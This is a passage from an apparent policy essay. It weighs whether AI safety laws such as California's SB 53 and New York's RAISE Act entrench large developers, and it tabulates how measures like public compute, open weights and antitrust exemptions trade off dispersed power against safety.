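Critics say that safety laws entrench large companies because compliance is a fixed cost. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are meant to avoid this. They require only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. California defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training Apertus took roughly 6 × 10²⁴, so a public model of that size is far below that threshold.

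Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, but about 0.04 per cent for Anthropic at its revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026. The critics are right that the burden falls unequally. But the newcomer in the earlier example had fixed costs of $10 billion a year, and another $20 million would add only 0.2 per cent. A company able to raise the $10 billion is unlikely to give up because it needs another $20 million.

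Other safety rules could entrench the leaders much more. If every new model had to wait six months for a licence, an established company could keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer would have nothing to sell. Requiring developers to be able to recall every copy of a model would rule out open-weight models.

### Which measures serve both aims

| Measure | Effect on dispersed power | Effect on safety | Overall |
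|---|---|---|---|
| Tested spare suppliers for public services | More power for buyers to refuse | Fewer single points of failure | Helps both |
| Public computing with an emergency reserve | Wider ownership of machines and more room to switch | Better continuity, and machines for outside safety testing | Helps both, if large enough |
| Public models well behind the frontier | More power to refuse for routine work | Little added risk | Mostly helps both |
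| Open weights at the frontier | More dispersed agency and power to refuse | Easier misuse that nobody can reverse | Gives up safety for plurality |
| More frontier developers | More suppliers to choose from | Less severe outages, but more racing and more chances of catastrophe | Often gives up safety for plurality |
| Passive public equity | Wider ownership of income, with little power to refuse | Little direct effect; possible conflict of interest for regulators | Helps neither much |
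| Banning Chinese open-weight models before building alternatives | Fewer ways to refuse | Less exposure to hidden flaws | Gives up plurality for safety |
| Supervised safety talks with smaller developers present | Little effect | Less pressure to race | Mostly helps safety |
| Broad antitrust exemption | Easier collusion among leaders | Possibly slower and more careful development | Gives up plurality for safety |
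| Published safety frameworks above a size threshold | A small extra cost for newcomers | Better information for regulators and customers | Helps safety at little cost to plurality |
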